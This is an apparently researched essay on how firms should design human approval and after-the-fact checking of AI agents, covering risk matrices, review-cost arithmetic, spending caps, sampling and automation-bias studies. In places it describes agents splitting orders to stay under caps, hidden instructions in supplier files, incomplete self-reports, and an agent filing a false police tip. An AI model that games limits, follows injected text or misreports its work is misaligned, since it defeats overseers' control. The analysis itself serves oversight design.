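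A firm could let the agent decide which actions to submit for approval, but then the agent's mistakes would also determine which actions people see. For example, an agent that treats "energy-saving" as a matter of style won't ask anyone about it. It is safer for the firm to write the rules itself and have software outside the model enforce them. AWS describes such a policy for processing claims. The agent gathers evidence, calculates eligibility and drafts a decision. It can complete routine cases alone, but the policy can hold exceptions for a person. Zhou and colleagues note that firms can adjust an agent's autonomy for each task and each tool.

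Rules about single actions can still miss a harmful series. Mitchell and colleagues warn that individually safe-seeming operations could combine in harmful ways. A shop might reasonably let its agent cut a price by 1 percent without approval, but thirty such cuts in a row would lower the price of a $29.99 kettle to about $22.18 without any employee's approval. A limit on the total change per week would catch this.

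Any workable version of universal approval therefore sorts decisions into those that wait for a person and those that don't. It differs from selective approval mainly in how it treats actions that nobody has classified. Suppose a developer gives the agent a new tool for issuing gift cards and forgets to write a rule for it. If unclassified actions wait by default, the first gift card will appear in an employee's approval queue. If they go ahead by default, the firm may not learn about the gift cards until customers start to spend them.

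## The case for approval only where a mistake would be costly

When a person has to approve every consequential action, many of the reviews change nothing. If an agent gets 196 of the kitchenware shop's 200 new listings right, an employee who spends ten hours approving the batch spends nearly all of that time on listings that were already fine. The more common recommendation is that a person approve only the decisions where a mistake would be expensive, hard to undo or fairly likely, and that the agent make the rest alone.

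Businesses sorted decisions this way before they had agents. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called consequential decisions that are nearly impossible to reverse "one-way doors" in a shareholder letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016). He wrote in a later letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, that reversible decisions can use a lightweight process. Rewording a kettle's description is usually reversible, while ordering 5,000 kettles from a factory is a one-way door.

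### The AI Decision Matrix

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) sorts decisions by ambiguity as well as risk. It draws on thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, conducted for a research centre at MIT's business school. In its AI Decision Matrix, ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer and high when several answers are reasonable. Risk is low when a mistake does little damage and is reversible. The kettle's capacity is unambiguous because the supplier's spreadsheet gives it as 1.7 litres, but whether to call the kettle "energy-saving" is ambiguous because nothing in the spreadsheet settles it.

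The two dimensions give four kinds of decision. The examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that was running more than fifty agents in early 2026.

| Kind of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting the customers for a marketing campaign | The agent, while a person watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | The agent within fixed limits; people handle exceptions |
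| Exploratory | High | Low | Drafting ideas and content for a campaign | People and the agent together |
| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | People, using the agents' analysis |

This scheme doesn't require a person to approve every case just because the risk is high. One NZ lets agents upgrade plans and open support tickets, and agents resolve more than 60 percent of customers' questions in its app. The company concluded that having a person respond to every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. Its leaders instead set the rule that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and used it to decide which interactions need a person. New agents start with small groups of customers, and every agent has a named manager who is accountable for its results.

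The interviews are good evidence of how executives at large companies think about the problem. They contain no error rates, so they can't show whether One NZ requires approval for the right decisions or whether companies that use the matrix make fewer costly mistakes.

### Singapore's framework for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives firms a more detailed list of things to consider. It defines risk as the likelihood of a failure combined with its impact. In the framework, a failure has more impact if the agent can see sensitive data, change records as well as read them, or take actions that are hard to reverse, for example because they create an obligation such as a contract or a sale. Failure is more likely if the task is complex, the agent chooses its own steps, or it reads material from outside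 the firm.

The firm controls many of these factors. A shop that worries about instructions hidden in suppliers' files can have one agent read the files and another, which never sees them, set prices. That makes a manipulated price less likely without adding a reviewer.

The framework includes an account from Dayos, a business automation software company that scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether the firm could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 percent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30 percent, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the last 10 percent, which includes security changes.

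Dayos describes everything in its first tier as reversible, but that depends on who makes the request. If an impostor requests a password reset, the firm can change the password again but can't take back any files the impostor has copied. The tier also includes requests for access to systems, which carry the same risk. Sorting by type of request works only if the harmful cases within a type are rare or another check catches them.

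### When a review pays for itself

A firm can use a simple calculation to decide exactly where to stop reviewing changes, which labels such as "low risk" don't make clear. Suppose a change is wrong with probability p, and a wrong change that goes live costs the firm L in refunds, lost sales and correction work. A reviewer catches a wrong change with probability r, and each review costs c, counting the reviewer's time and the delay.

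Without review, the average loss per change is p × L. With review, the firm pays c every time and still suffers the mistakes that the reviewer misses, so the average cost is c + p × (1 − r) × L. Review is cheaper when

c + p × (1 − r) × L < p × L, which simplifies to **p × r × L > c**.

The left side of the simplified rule is the average loss that one review prevents.

For example, a shop's agent fills in a kettle's colour when the supplier leaves it blank, and 2 percent of these colours are wrong. A wrong colour costs the shop only $3 on average, because most customers can see the kettle in the photo. A reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors and takes two minutes per colour, which costs $0.50. Each review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $3, or 4.8 cents. The review costs about ten times as much as it saves, so the shop should let the agent publish the colour without approval.

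Suppose the agent writes that a water filter protects against stomach infections. If a false health claim costs $5,000 and the other numbers stay the same, a $0.50 review prevents $80 of loss on average, so the shop should review every such claim. With these values of p, r and c, review is worth paying for when a mistake would cost more than $31.25, roughly the price of one kettle.

The quality expert W. E. Deming proposed a similar cutoff for factories in 1986, according to Michel Baudin's blog (2017). Under his rule, a factory should inspect every part if the proportion of defective parts is above the cutoff, and none if it is below. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Under that rule, using a single confidence threshold for every field is usually a mistake,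 because a wrong payment amount costs more than a wrong description.

Delay can cost more than the reviewer's wages. If a price cut waits overnight for approval and the shop loses two sales, each with a margin of $12.79, the review costs about $26 instead of $0.50. With p and r unchanged, approval is then worthwhile only if a wrong price would cost more than about $1,630.

The cost of a review also rises when reviewers are busy, because each review delays everything behind it in the queue. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model a reviewer who accounts for this delay. Their threshold has the same form as the rule above: the cost of the reviewer's time divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the loss from an error. In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common and the queue gets longer, and the chance of error below which the reviewer ignores a draft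 rises from 11 to 33 percent. A reviewer who is minimising costs can therefore check less carefully when more of the work is bad. This result comes from a model, not from observations of real reviewers.

The rule assumes that r is fixed and p is known, but reviewers may catch less as their workload grows, and a firm may have only the agent's own estimate of p. It also assumes that reviewers never reject a good change or introduce a mistake of their own. Finally, it compares only average costs. A 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 has the same average cost as a certain loss of $1,000, but only the first could close a small shop, so the shop's owner has reason to review more than the rule suggests.

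### When one mistake affects many listings

The colour example also assumes that each error is independent of the others. An agent that misreads "s/s" throughout a spreadsheet breaks this assumption.

Suppose 500 listings use one supplier's colour codes, and there is a 2 percent chance that the agent has misunderstood the codes and got all 500 colours wrong. The average loss is the same as before, $30 for the batch. But the shop now has no errors in 98 batches out of 100 and loses $1,500 in each of the other two, instead of having about ten wrong colours in every batch.

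This makes the first review much more valuable. A reviewer who checks one listing has an 80 percent chance of noticing a fault that would cost $1,500, so the review prevents $24 of loss on average. A second reviewer who independently checks another listing adds $4.80, because the second review helps only when the first reviewer missed the fault. A third review adds $0.96 and a fourth adds $0.19, which is less than the review costs. The shop should therefore review three of the 500 listings, although it wouldn't be worth reviewing any if the errors were independent.

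A firm won't know in advance which listings share a fault, but it can make a reasonable guess by grouping changes that have the same supplier, template or instruction. It can then check a few from each group before releasing the rest. This wouldn't find an isolated error, such as one misread row, so it is better suited to repeated mistakes that each cost little than to expensive one-off mistakes.

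### How flagging changes the workload

A firm that requires approval only where a mistake would be costly sorts changes by type, but it can also use software to flag suspicious changes within a type. Flagged changes wait for a person's approval, and the rest go live.

If a marketplace makes 10,000 changes a day and 100 of them are bad, software that catches 90 percent of the bad changes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones will produce 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms. Only about 15 percent of those 585 flags are correct, even though the software classifies about 95 percent of all changes correctly, because good changes outnumber bad ones 99 to 1.

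Reviewing the flagged changes takes 19.5 hours at two minutes each. If the reviewers recognise 80 percent of the 90 bad changes among them, they stop 72. The other 18 reach customers, along with the 10 that the software missed, for a total of 28. Reviewing all 10,000 changes would take 333 hours and, at the same 80 percent, would still let 20 bad changes through. In this example, reviewing only the flagged changes cuts review time by 94 percent but lets eight more bad changes through each day.

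The marketplace can adjust the software's threshold, which is how suspicious a change must look before the software flags it. A lower threshold catches more bad changes but also causes more false alarms. The table compares the original setting with two other plausible ones.

| Threshold | Bad changes flagged | False alarms | Review time | Bad changes live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 99 | 5.6 hours | 44 |
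| Original | 90 | 495 | 19.5 hours | 28 |
| Low | 95 | 1,485 | 52.7 hours | 24 |

Lowering the threshold from high to the original level adds 416 reviews and stops 16 more bad changes. At $0.50 a review, that is $13 for each bad change stopped. Lowering it again to the low level adds another 995 reviews and stops only four more, at about $124 each. That expense is reasonable for health claims but wasteful for colours, so a firm needs a different threshold for each.

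When the agent makes fewer mistakes, a smaller share of the flags are correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 changes are bad, the original setting still produces about 509 flags, and fewer than 2 percent of them catch a bad change. The firm should then raise the threshold or stop reviewing the kinds of change where a mistake does less damage, since each review prevents much less loss than before.

How well an agent flags work for review can matter more than small differences in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. At 10,000 changes a day, that gap would mean 960 more daily reviews. A firm choosing between two agents should therefore consider how much review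 each one needs as well as how accurate it is.

All of this depends on having enough reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as an inequality in which the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' available time. Suppose the marketplace has 12 hours of reviewing time instead of 19.5. Its staff can check 360 flags, leaving 225 unchecked. If those go live at the end of the day, about 56 bad changes reach customers, twice as many as planned. If they wait, the backlog grows by 225 every day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload in advance for each reviewer and risk level. A firm that reaches the maximum can slow the agent down so that staff don't approve items without checking them just to clear the queue.

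### Limits that software can enforce

Some costly mistakes are easy to describe in advance, and software can block them without a reviewer. A price band might let the agent charge between $24 and $34 for the kettle. The $26.99 promotion then takes effect at once, and the pricing tool rejects the mistyped $2.69. A spending cap stops any purchase order above, say, $500.

A firm can block an agent from whole categories of products or actions, such as baby bottles or changes to a supplier's bank details. It can enforce this reliably when the category is a field in its records. Blocking a type of claim is harder, because a health claim can appear in any sentence of a product description.

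These limits can be combined with approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows permitted ones, and sends everything else to a person. Because the prohibitions come first, a general permission to edit listings can't override a ban on editing baby products. If the rules' categories are too broad, the gate stops harmless actions, and if they are too narrow, somebody has to maintain hundreds of them.

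With an advance purchase authorisation, a person approves the terms of a purchase before the agent finds a seller. For example, a shop's buyer might authorise up to 300 kettles from either of two suppliers, at no more than $14.50 each, by the end of the month. The agent can then accept a good offer at night without waking anyone, and the shop can't spend more than $4,350. The buyer still has to think about quality in advance, since a bad kettle at $14 would satisfy all these terms.

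Small orders can add up, just as small price cuts can. Under a cap of $500 per order, an agent can place 40 orders of $450 and spend $18,000. If the purchasing tool rejects one large order, even an agent that is working normally and hasn't been attacked may split it into small ones, because that is an obvious way to finish the task.

A firm therefore also needs limits on the total, such as a maximum amount per day and number of orders per hour. Singapore's framework includes an example from Terminal 3, a data privacy company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources authorises the employee records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims, and a ceiling for the whole bank transfer. Secure hardware outside the agent checks every action against these terms, so even a thousand small expense claims, each within its cap, couldn't together exceed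 the ceiling.

The total has to include every way money can leave the business. Ten agents with a daily limit of $2,000 each can spend $20,000 a day, and an agent that reaches its refund limit may still be able to issue gift cards. Daily limits also reset, so an agent that starts buying the wrong stock on Friday can spend $6,000 before anyone returns on Monday.

### Guessed losses, rare disasters and drift

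The main objection to sorting decisions by the cost of a mistake is that the figures, such as the $3 for a wrong colour and the $5,000 for a false health claim, are guesses. A manager who wants fewer approvals can guess low.

For many decisions, a rough guess at L is enough, because the firm only needs to know whether it is above or below $31.25. The colour estimate would have to be ten times too low to change the answer, and the health-claim estimate 160 times too high. If L is close to $31.25, a wrong guess does little harm, because reviewing and not reviewing cost about the same. Spending caps also help, since they replace a guess about the largest possible purchase with a known figure.

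A more serious problem is that a firm may ignore losses that fall on other people. Amazon's wrong description of Sarah Burzio's stress ball cost Amazon little, because Burzio had to deal with the customers. A firm that counts only its own refunds will require human approval for too few decisions from the point of view of its suppliers and customers. The rule can include their losses, but it doesn't require a firm to count them.

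The data may also lack the worst cases. Suppose attribute errors usually cost $3, but one in 2,000 costs $200,000 because a wrong attribute, such as a voltage, leads to an injury. The true average is then about $103, which is enough to justify review. But a firm that looks back at its last 1,000 errors has a 61 percent chance of finding no such case, in which case it would conclude that the average is $3.

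A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a reviewer finds no errors in 1,000 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 cases without an error. For the $5,000 health claim, review pays for itself even if only 1 in 8,000 claims is false, so the shop would need around 24,000 correct claims in a row before it could safely stop checking, and more if many came from the same template.

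Defenders of selective approval can reply that a firm should sort such decisions by the worst plausible outcome for each field, not by its own loss records, and require approval wherever that outcome includes an injury or a lawsuit. The paper on financial documents also proposes a separate maximum error rate for every critical field, so that good results in other fields can't offset errors in that one. An agent that is nearly perfect on colours and materials would still have to meet the limit for voltages. These measures work only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and the firm depends on its rule for unclassified actions to handle the rest.

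The third objection is that the firm's tiers will change over time. One NZ's marketing teams still review the customer groups that an agent selects, but Sebastian and colleagues expect that the teams may give it more autonomy as their confidence grows. The teams first used agents to draft content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. The researchers classify this as a move from low-risk to high-risk decisions and say it raises new questions about governance.

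Firms face steady economic pressure to review fewer agent decisions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, which encourages firms to deploy agents without verification. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check. In this model, a small improvement in the AI can shift the worker's best choice from checking its output to not checking at all.

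Firms can also drift towards requiring too much approval. In a passage quoted in Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos*, Amazon's founder warned that growing organisations tend to use their slowest process for most decisions, including reversible ones. One embarrassing mistake may lead a firm to require approval for a whole category of decisions, and people get little credit for removing the requirement later.

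A firm can reasonably give an agent more autonomy if p really has fallen, because under the cost rule, fewer decisions then need review. Relaxing a rule just because nobody has complained is dangerous. IMDA suggests treating an increase in autonomy as a material change that may need a full governance review, like a switch to a new model. The firm also needs evidence about the decisions it no longer reviews, and a random audit can provide some. If a shop audits 300 unreviewed changes and finds no errors, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent are wrong. That is enough to let the agent change the colours without approval, but far from enough for the health claims.

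## The case for letting agents act and checking afterwards

Supporters of the most permissive view would let agents make most decisions without prior approval and put the firm's effort into noticing mistakes early and undoing them. A shop that lets its agent publish kettle colours and audits a few hundred of them later already follows part of this approach. Sellers have long used repricers, software that changes prices automatically, in the same way.

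### Volume, delay and batches

Amazon's catalogue holds hundreds of millions of products and takes in millions of new or edited listings a day, according to Amazon Science. Approving one million changes at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, a day's work for more than 4,000 people. Smaller firms have the same problem when their agents write faster than their staff can read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of each action as "already showing strain".

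Humans can approve a high volume of agents' work when a marketplace spreads the task among its sellers. Amazon's *Going beyond AI assistants* reports that more than 900,000 sellers have used its listing generator, and that each new listing goes to its seller to approve or edit. A shop with one employee and several agents can't divide the work this way.

Waiting for approval also makes mistakes harder to trace. Suppose a manager approves an agent's changes once a week, and 1,000 new titles, prices and photos go live on Friday. If kettle sales fall over the weekend, it is hard to tell which change was responsible. If each change had gone live when it was ready, only a few would have gone live just before sales fell.

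DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, which summarises a research programme on software delivery, reports that approval by outside boards or senior managers slowed software teams down, and found no evidence that it reduced the share of changes that failed. Slow approval led teams to release larger batches less often, which made releases riskier. But DORA recommends that a colleague close to the work review each change, so its findings count against distant approvers more than against approval itself.

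*Implementing Technology Change* (FCA, 2021), a review by Britain's financial regulator, examined over a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Frequent releases can make incidents less likely and less damaging, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. Firms with well-established governance also had more successful changes, which suggests that frequent releases need some supervision.

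### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy offers evidence that people move away from approving each action as they gain experience. The study covered tool calls from Anthropic's business customers and the use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and see when users stepped in.

Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for every action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

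Anthropic interprets this as users moving, with experience, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

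The study tracked what users did but didn't count how many mistakes they caught. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing context or a correction, and in another 17 percent they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up before their 750th session. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the shift may come from its default settings, which start everyone on manual approval. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it benefits when customers let the agent run longer.

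Most of this evidence comes from programming, where developers can test new code before releasing it. Those tests can't verify a physical detail of a product, like whether a kettle is stainless steel. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Users who interrupt an agent are watching it work, so the study provides little evidence about how effective it is to check afterwards, as a shop owner does when reading the log on Monday. Supervision can also lapse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that the amount of oversight software practitioners give an agent depends on time pressure as well as risk and trust.

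Anthropic has since made automatic approval the default for many of its customers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a second model that checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person for approval. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

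The same announcement reports that users approved 97 percent of requests for single actions but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them. This suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with its separate steps, which is a reason to ask for fewer, larger approvals and to check afterwards. The gap doesn't prove that users were careless, because many of the single actions were probably harmless.

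Adobe uses auto mode for work similar to that of an online shop. Its agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries without asking permission at each step, and engineers then review the finished changes. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding, but reads each of the agent's code reviews when the work affects other teams. In both cases, a person checks the result before it reaches others.

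### How many changes to check

Some faults are easier to find after the agent has acted. An employee who approves prices one at a time may find each one reasonable and miss a pattern that is visible only across several hundred, such as the agent always undercutting the cheapest competitor, even when that competitor is out of stock. Customers also provide evidence of errors, but only after publication. Amazon's catalogue team uses returns, bad reviews and sellers' appeals to find product details that its models got wrong.

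A firm can work out how many changes it needs to check. If 1 percent of changes are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen changes are all correct is 0.99ⁿ. To be 95 percent sure of finding at least one error, the firm needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 checks. If the reviewer recognises only 80 percent of errors, it takes 373.

The sample needed is the same size for 10,000 changes as for 10 million, so sampling suits very large catalogues. But finding one error doesn't fix the others. In a million changes with an error rate of 1 percent, a sample of 299 would contain about three of the 10,000 errors. The firm can search for the rest if they share a cause, such as a misread supplier code, but if they are unrelated, nearly all of them will remain in the catalogue.

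Sampling also takes time to reveal faults. Suppose a shop's agent makes 200 changes a day and an employee checks ten of them at random. If a fault spoils 1 percent of changes, the shop needs 30 days of checks for a 95 percent chance of catching an example, and by then about 60 bad changes have gone live. A fault that spoils 10 percent of changes takes only three days to catch with the same probability, but about 60 bad changes go live in that time too.

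The two totals match because the number of bad changes that get through depends on the share the shop checks. If it checks one in twenty and recognises every error it sees, an average of 20 bad changes go live by the time it catches one. Twenty wrong colours at $3 each cost $60, while twenty false health claims at $5,000 each cost $100,000. A shop that wants to act first and check later can therefore ask whether it could afford 20 such mistakes.

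A firm that wants the same assurance about each supplier needs a separate sample from each, which means 14,950 checks for 50 suppliers. Amazon's catalogue team reduces this work by checking the lessons its models have learned. The system writes these lessons from past errors and adds the relevant ones to the models' instructions. Experts can read and correct the lessons, and trace a wrong attribute to the lesson that influenced it. This finds bad lessons efficiently, but it won't catch a colour that a model made up.

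### What a firm needs before it can check afterwards

Safin and Balta point out that people can assess a system afterwards only if its designers made its output assessable. A shop can start with a log that records every change, the old value, the material the agent read and the instruction it followed. An employee who finds that the agent misread "s/s" as silver can then find every other listing with the same mistake. The software around the agent should write the log, because the agent's own summary may leave out the error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that having a person in the loop is meaningful only if that person can see into it independently.

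The shop also has to keep earlier versions of its pages and be able to restore them individually. If the agent damages 3,000 descriptions on Monday and staff correct 40 other pages on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's whole catalogue would erase the corrections. Keeping the old text also does not guarantee a quick repair, as Amazon needed almost a month to restore one seller's title.

Staged release limits the damage from a new instruction or template by applying it to a few products first. A shop with 10,000 products might start with 100, continue with 1,000 and then do the rest. If the template breaks every page, it damages only 100 before the shop can stop it. If it breaks 1 percent of pages, there is a 63 percent chance that the first 100 include at least one broken page, so finding none is weak evidence that the template is safe. The shop should choose the first 100 products at random, since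 a group from one supplier might not contain the data that causes the fault.

Alarms on totals can catch what the sample misses. An alarm on the average margin, for example, can stop the pricing agent within an hour of a sudden fall. Complaints and returns take longer to arrive. A shop-wide figure can also hide a serious problem with one supplier. If returns double from 5 to 10 percent for a supplier that accounts for 2 percent of sales, the shop's overall return rate rises only from 5 to 5.1 percent. The shop therefore also needs alarms for each supplier or category.

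When an alarm sounds, somebody has to be able to stop the agent, cancel any emails and orders it has queued, and restore the earlier state. A firm should practise this on a few real listings and time it. If restoring them takes six hours, every mistake will last at least that long, however quickly the alarm sounds.

### When a change can't be taken back

Correcting the kettle's mistyped price of $2.69 doesn't undo orders already placed, and the shop loses $11.51, plus postage, on each kettle it ships at that price. To avoid that loss, it has to catch the mistake before the next sale. If the kettle sells twelve times a day, an order will probably arrive long before a nightly check. A spare lid that sells once a month has about a 97 percent chance of getting no orders on any given day, so a nightly check could be enough for the lid but not for the kettle.

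Anthropic's finding that only 0.8 percent of tool calls looked irreversible may understate the risk for shops. The researchers judged each call in isolation and couldn't follow a series of actions. A price edit would probably count as reversible, even if customers placed orders before anyone corrected it.

Correcting a false claim doesn't inform the customers who have already relied on it. If a page said for a weekend that a water filter protects against stomach infections, the shop has to contact everyone who bought the filter in that time, and some of them may already have drunk the water. It can reach them only if its records show which version of the page was live when each customer ordered.

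Other websites may also have copied the mistake. If Amazon's Shop Direct has taken a description from a merchant's site, an error in it can stay on Amazon until the next refresh, even after the merchant fixes it. A social media post can remain in screenshots after the firm deletes it.

The people affected may also learn of an agent's action late. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police say Anthropic didn't tell them for months (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). A log helps outsiders who can't see it only if the firm reads it and tells them what happened.

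Payments are harder still to check afterwards, because the firm may never get the money back. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking a person about an irreversible action only after taking it as "notification rather than control". A firm can avoid this problem by delaying the transfer after the agent approves it. For example, the agent could approve invoices all day while the payment software holds the money until five o'clock, giving an employee time to stop a wrong payment. Suppliers would still get paid the same day, but the firm would be relying on a veto window before the transfer rather than a check after it.

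## Whether human approvers catch the errors

An approval step protects the firm only if the reviewer notices the mistake. The calculations above are based on a reviewer catching 80 percent of mistakes, but in experiments the share ranged from about 25 percent to more than 90 percent.

Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, which call for different remedies. They tend to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough (automation bias), and their attention declines as requests pile up (approval fatigue). They also miss more errors when errors are rare, even if they are rested and don't trust the machine. Some reviewers lack the time or information to judge a request, and others are under pressure to keep work moving. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that people who only review may eventually lose the skills they need to review well.

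### Experiments with AI agents

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

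One group of 34 people had to allow or refuse every action. They allowed the unrequested actions 96 times out of 238, or 40 percent. Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as the 30 that let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want. Excluding that call, the group still allowed 32 percent, and 12 people let the agent delete the timesheet. Participants took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

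Showing people fewer requests didn't improve their decisions. A second group saw only ten actions, which a model had flagged for human review. These included all seven unrequested actions, and the group allowed 46 percent of them. A third group first set its own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. Most of the rules told the agent to ask, and when it did, participants allowed 67 percent of the unrequested actions. This last result is less certain because Yan recruited some of the third group after random assignment had ended, and because everyone in that group saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

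The participants had no money or files of their own at stake, so an employee might be more careful. But they made at most 18 decisions, far fewer than an employee with 200 listings to approve.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice errors in an agent's work. They first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer, although the participants could inspect each of the agent's steps. In a simpler task, ordering a pizza, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

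The researchers then designed a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old screen that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

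The test had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, the result is a warning for firms that hope to solve the problem with a better approval screen. An employee who reads on the screen that the agent checked the manufacturer's site and compared five kettles may feel sure about "brushed silver" without having seen any evidence for it.

### When the AI is usually right

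Automation bias can get worse as the AI improves. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, before language-model agents were in common use. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software job that required mathematical ability. He had the candidates' scores from a mathematics test, so he knew which choices were correct. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with a perfect, good or weaker AI that made recommendations, or with no AI, and told them which kind they had.

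Recruiters with better AI assessed candidates less accurately than recruiters with weaker AI did. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to choose the recommended candidate automatically. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who could improve on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with the better AI.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which checking takes effort, and people check only if the AI's advice leaves them in enough doubt. They decide correctly with a useless AI because they do all the work themselves, and with a perfect AI because they don't need to check. They make mistakes when the AI is in between, good enough to discourage checking but still sometimes wrong. An agent that gets 196 of 200 listings right could easily be in this range.

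*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In more than 95 percent of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

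When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together outperformed people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. When the same researchers used bird photographs, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

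The choice of approver therefore matters a great deal. A buyer who has handled hundreds of kettles may know when the agent is wrong, while a temporary worker may introduce errors into accurate listings. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, so a business can't rely on either to make up for a lack of expertise.

Most of these experiments predate today's agents and measured overall performance, whereas a firm may care more about a few expensive errors. A reviewer who introduces ten colour errors but catches one dangerous voltage error lowers overall accuracy and still saves the firm money.

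### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for objects in simulated baggage scans. Participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 bag in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the effect has also appeared in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

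People can miss rare items far more often than common ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

People miss rare targets partly because they get used to answering "nothing here" and do so too quickly, and partly because their attention drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, concluded that mind wandering explains most of these misses.

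The percentages may not carry over to product listings. A screener can recognize a gun in a suitcase by sight, but a reviewer has to check a listed wattage against another source to know that it's wrong. Rare errors might therefore be even harder to catch in listings.

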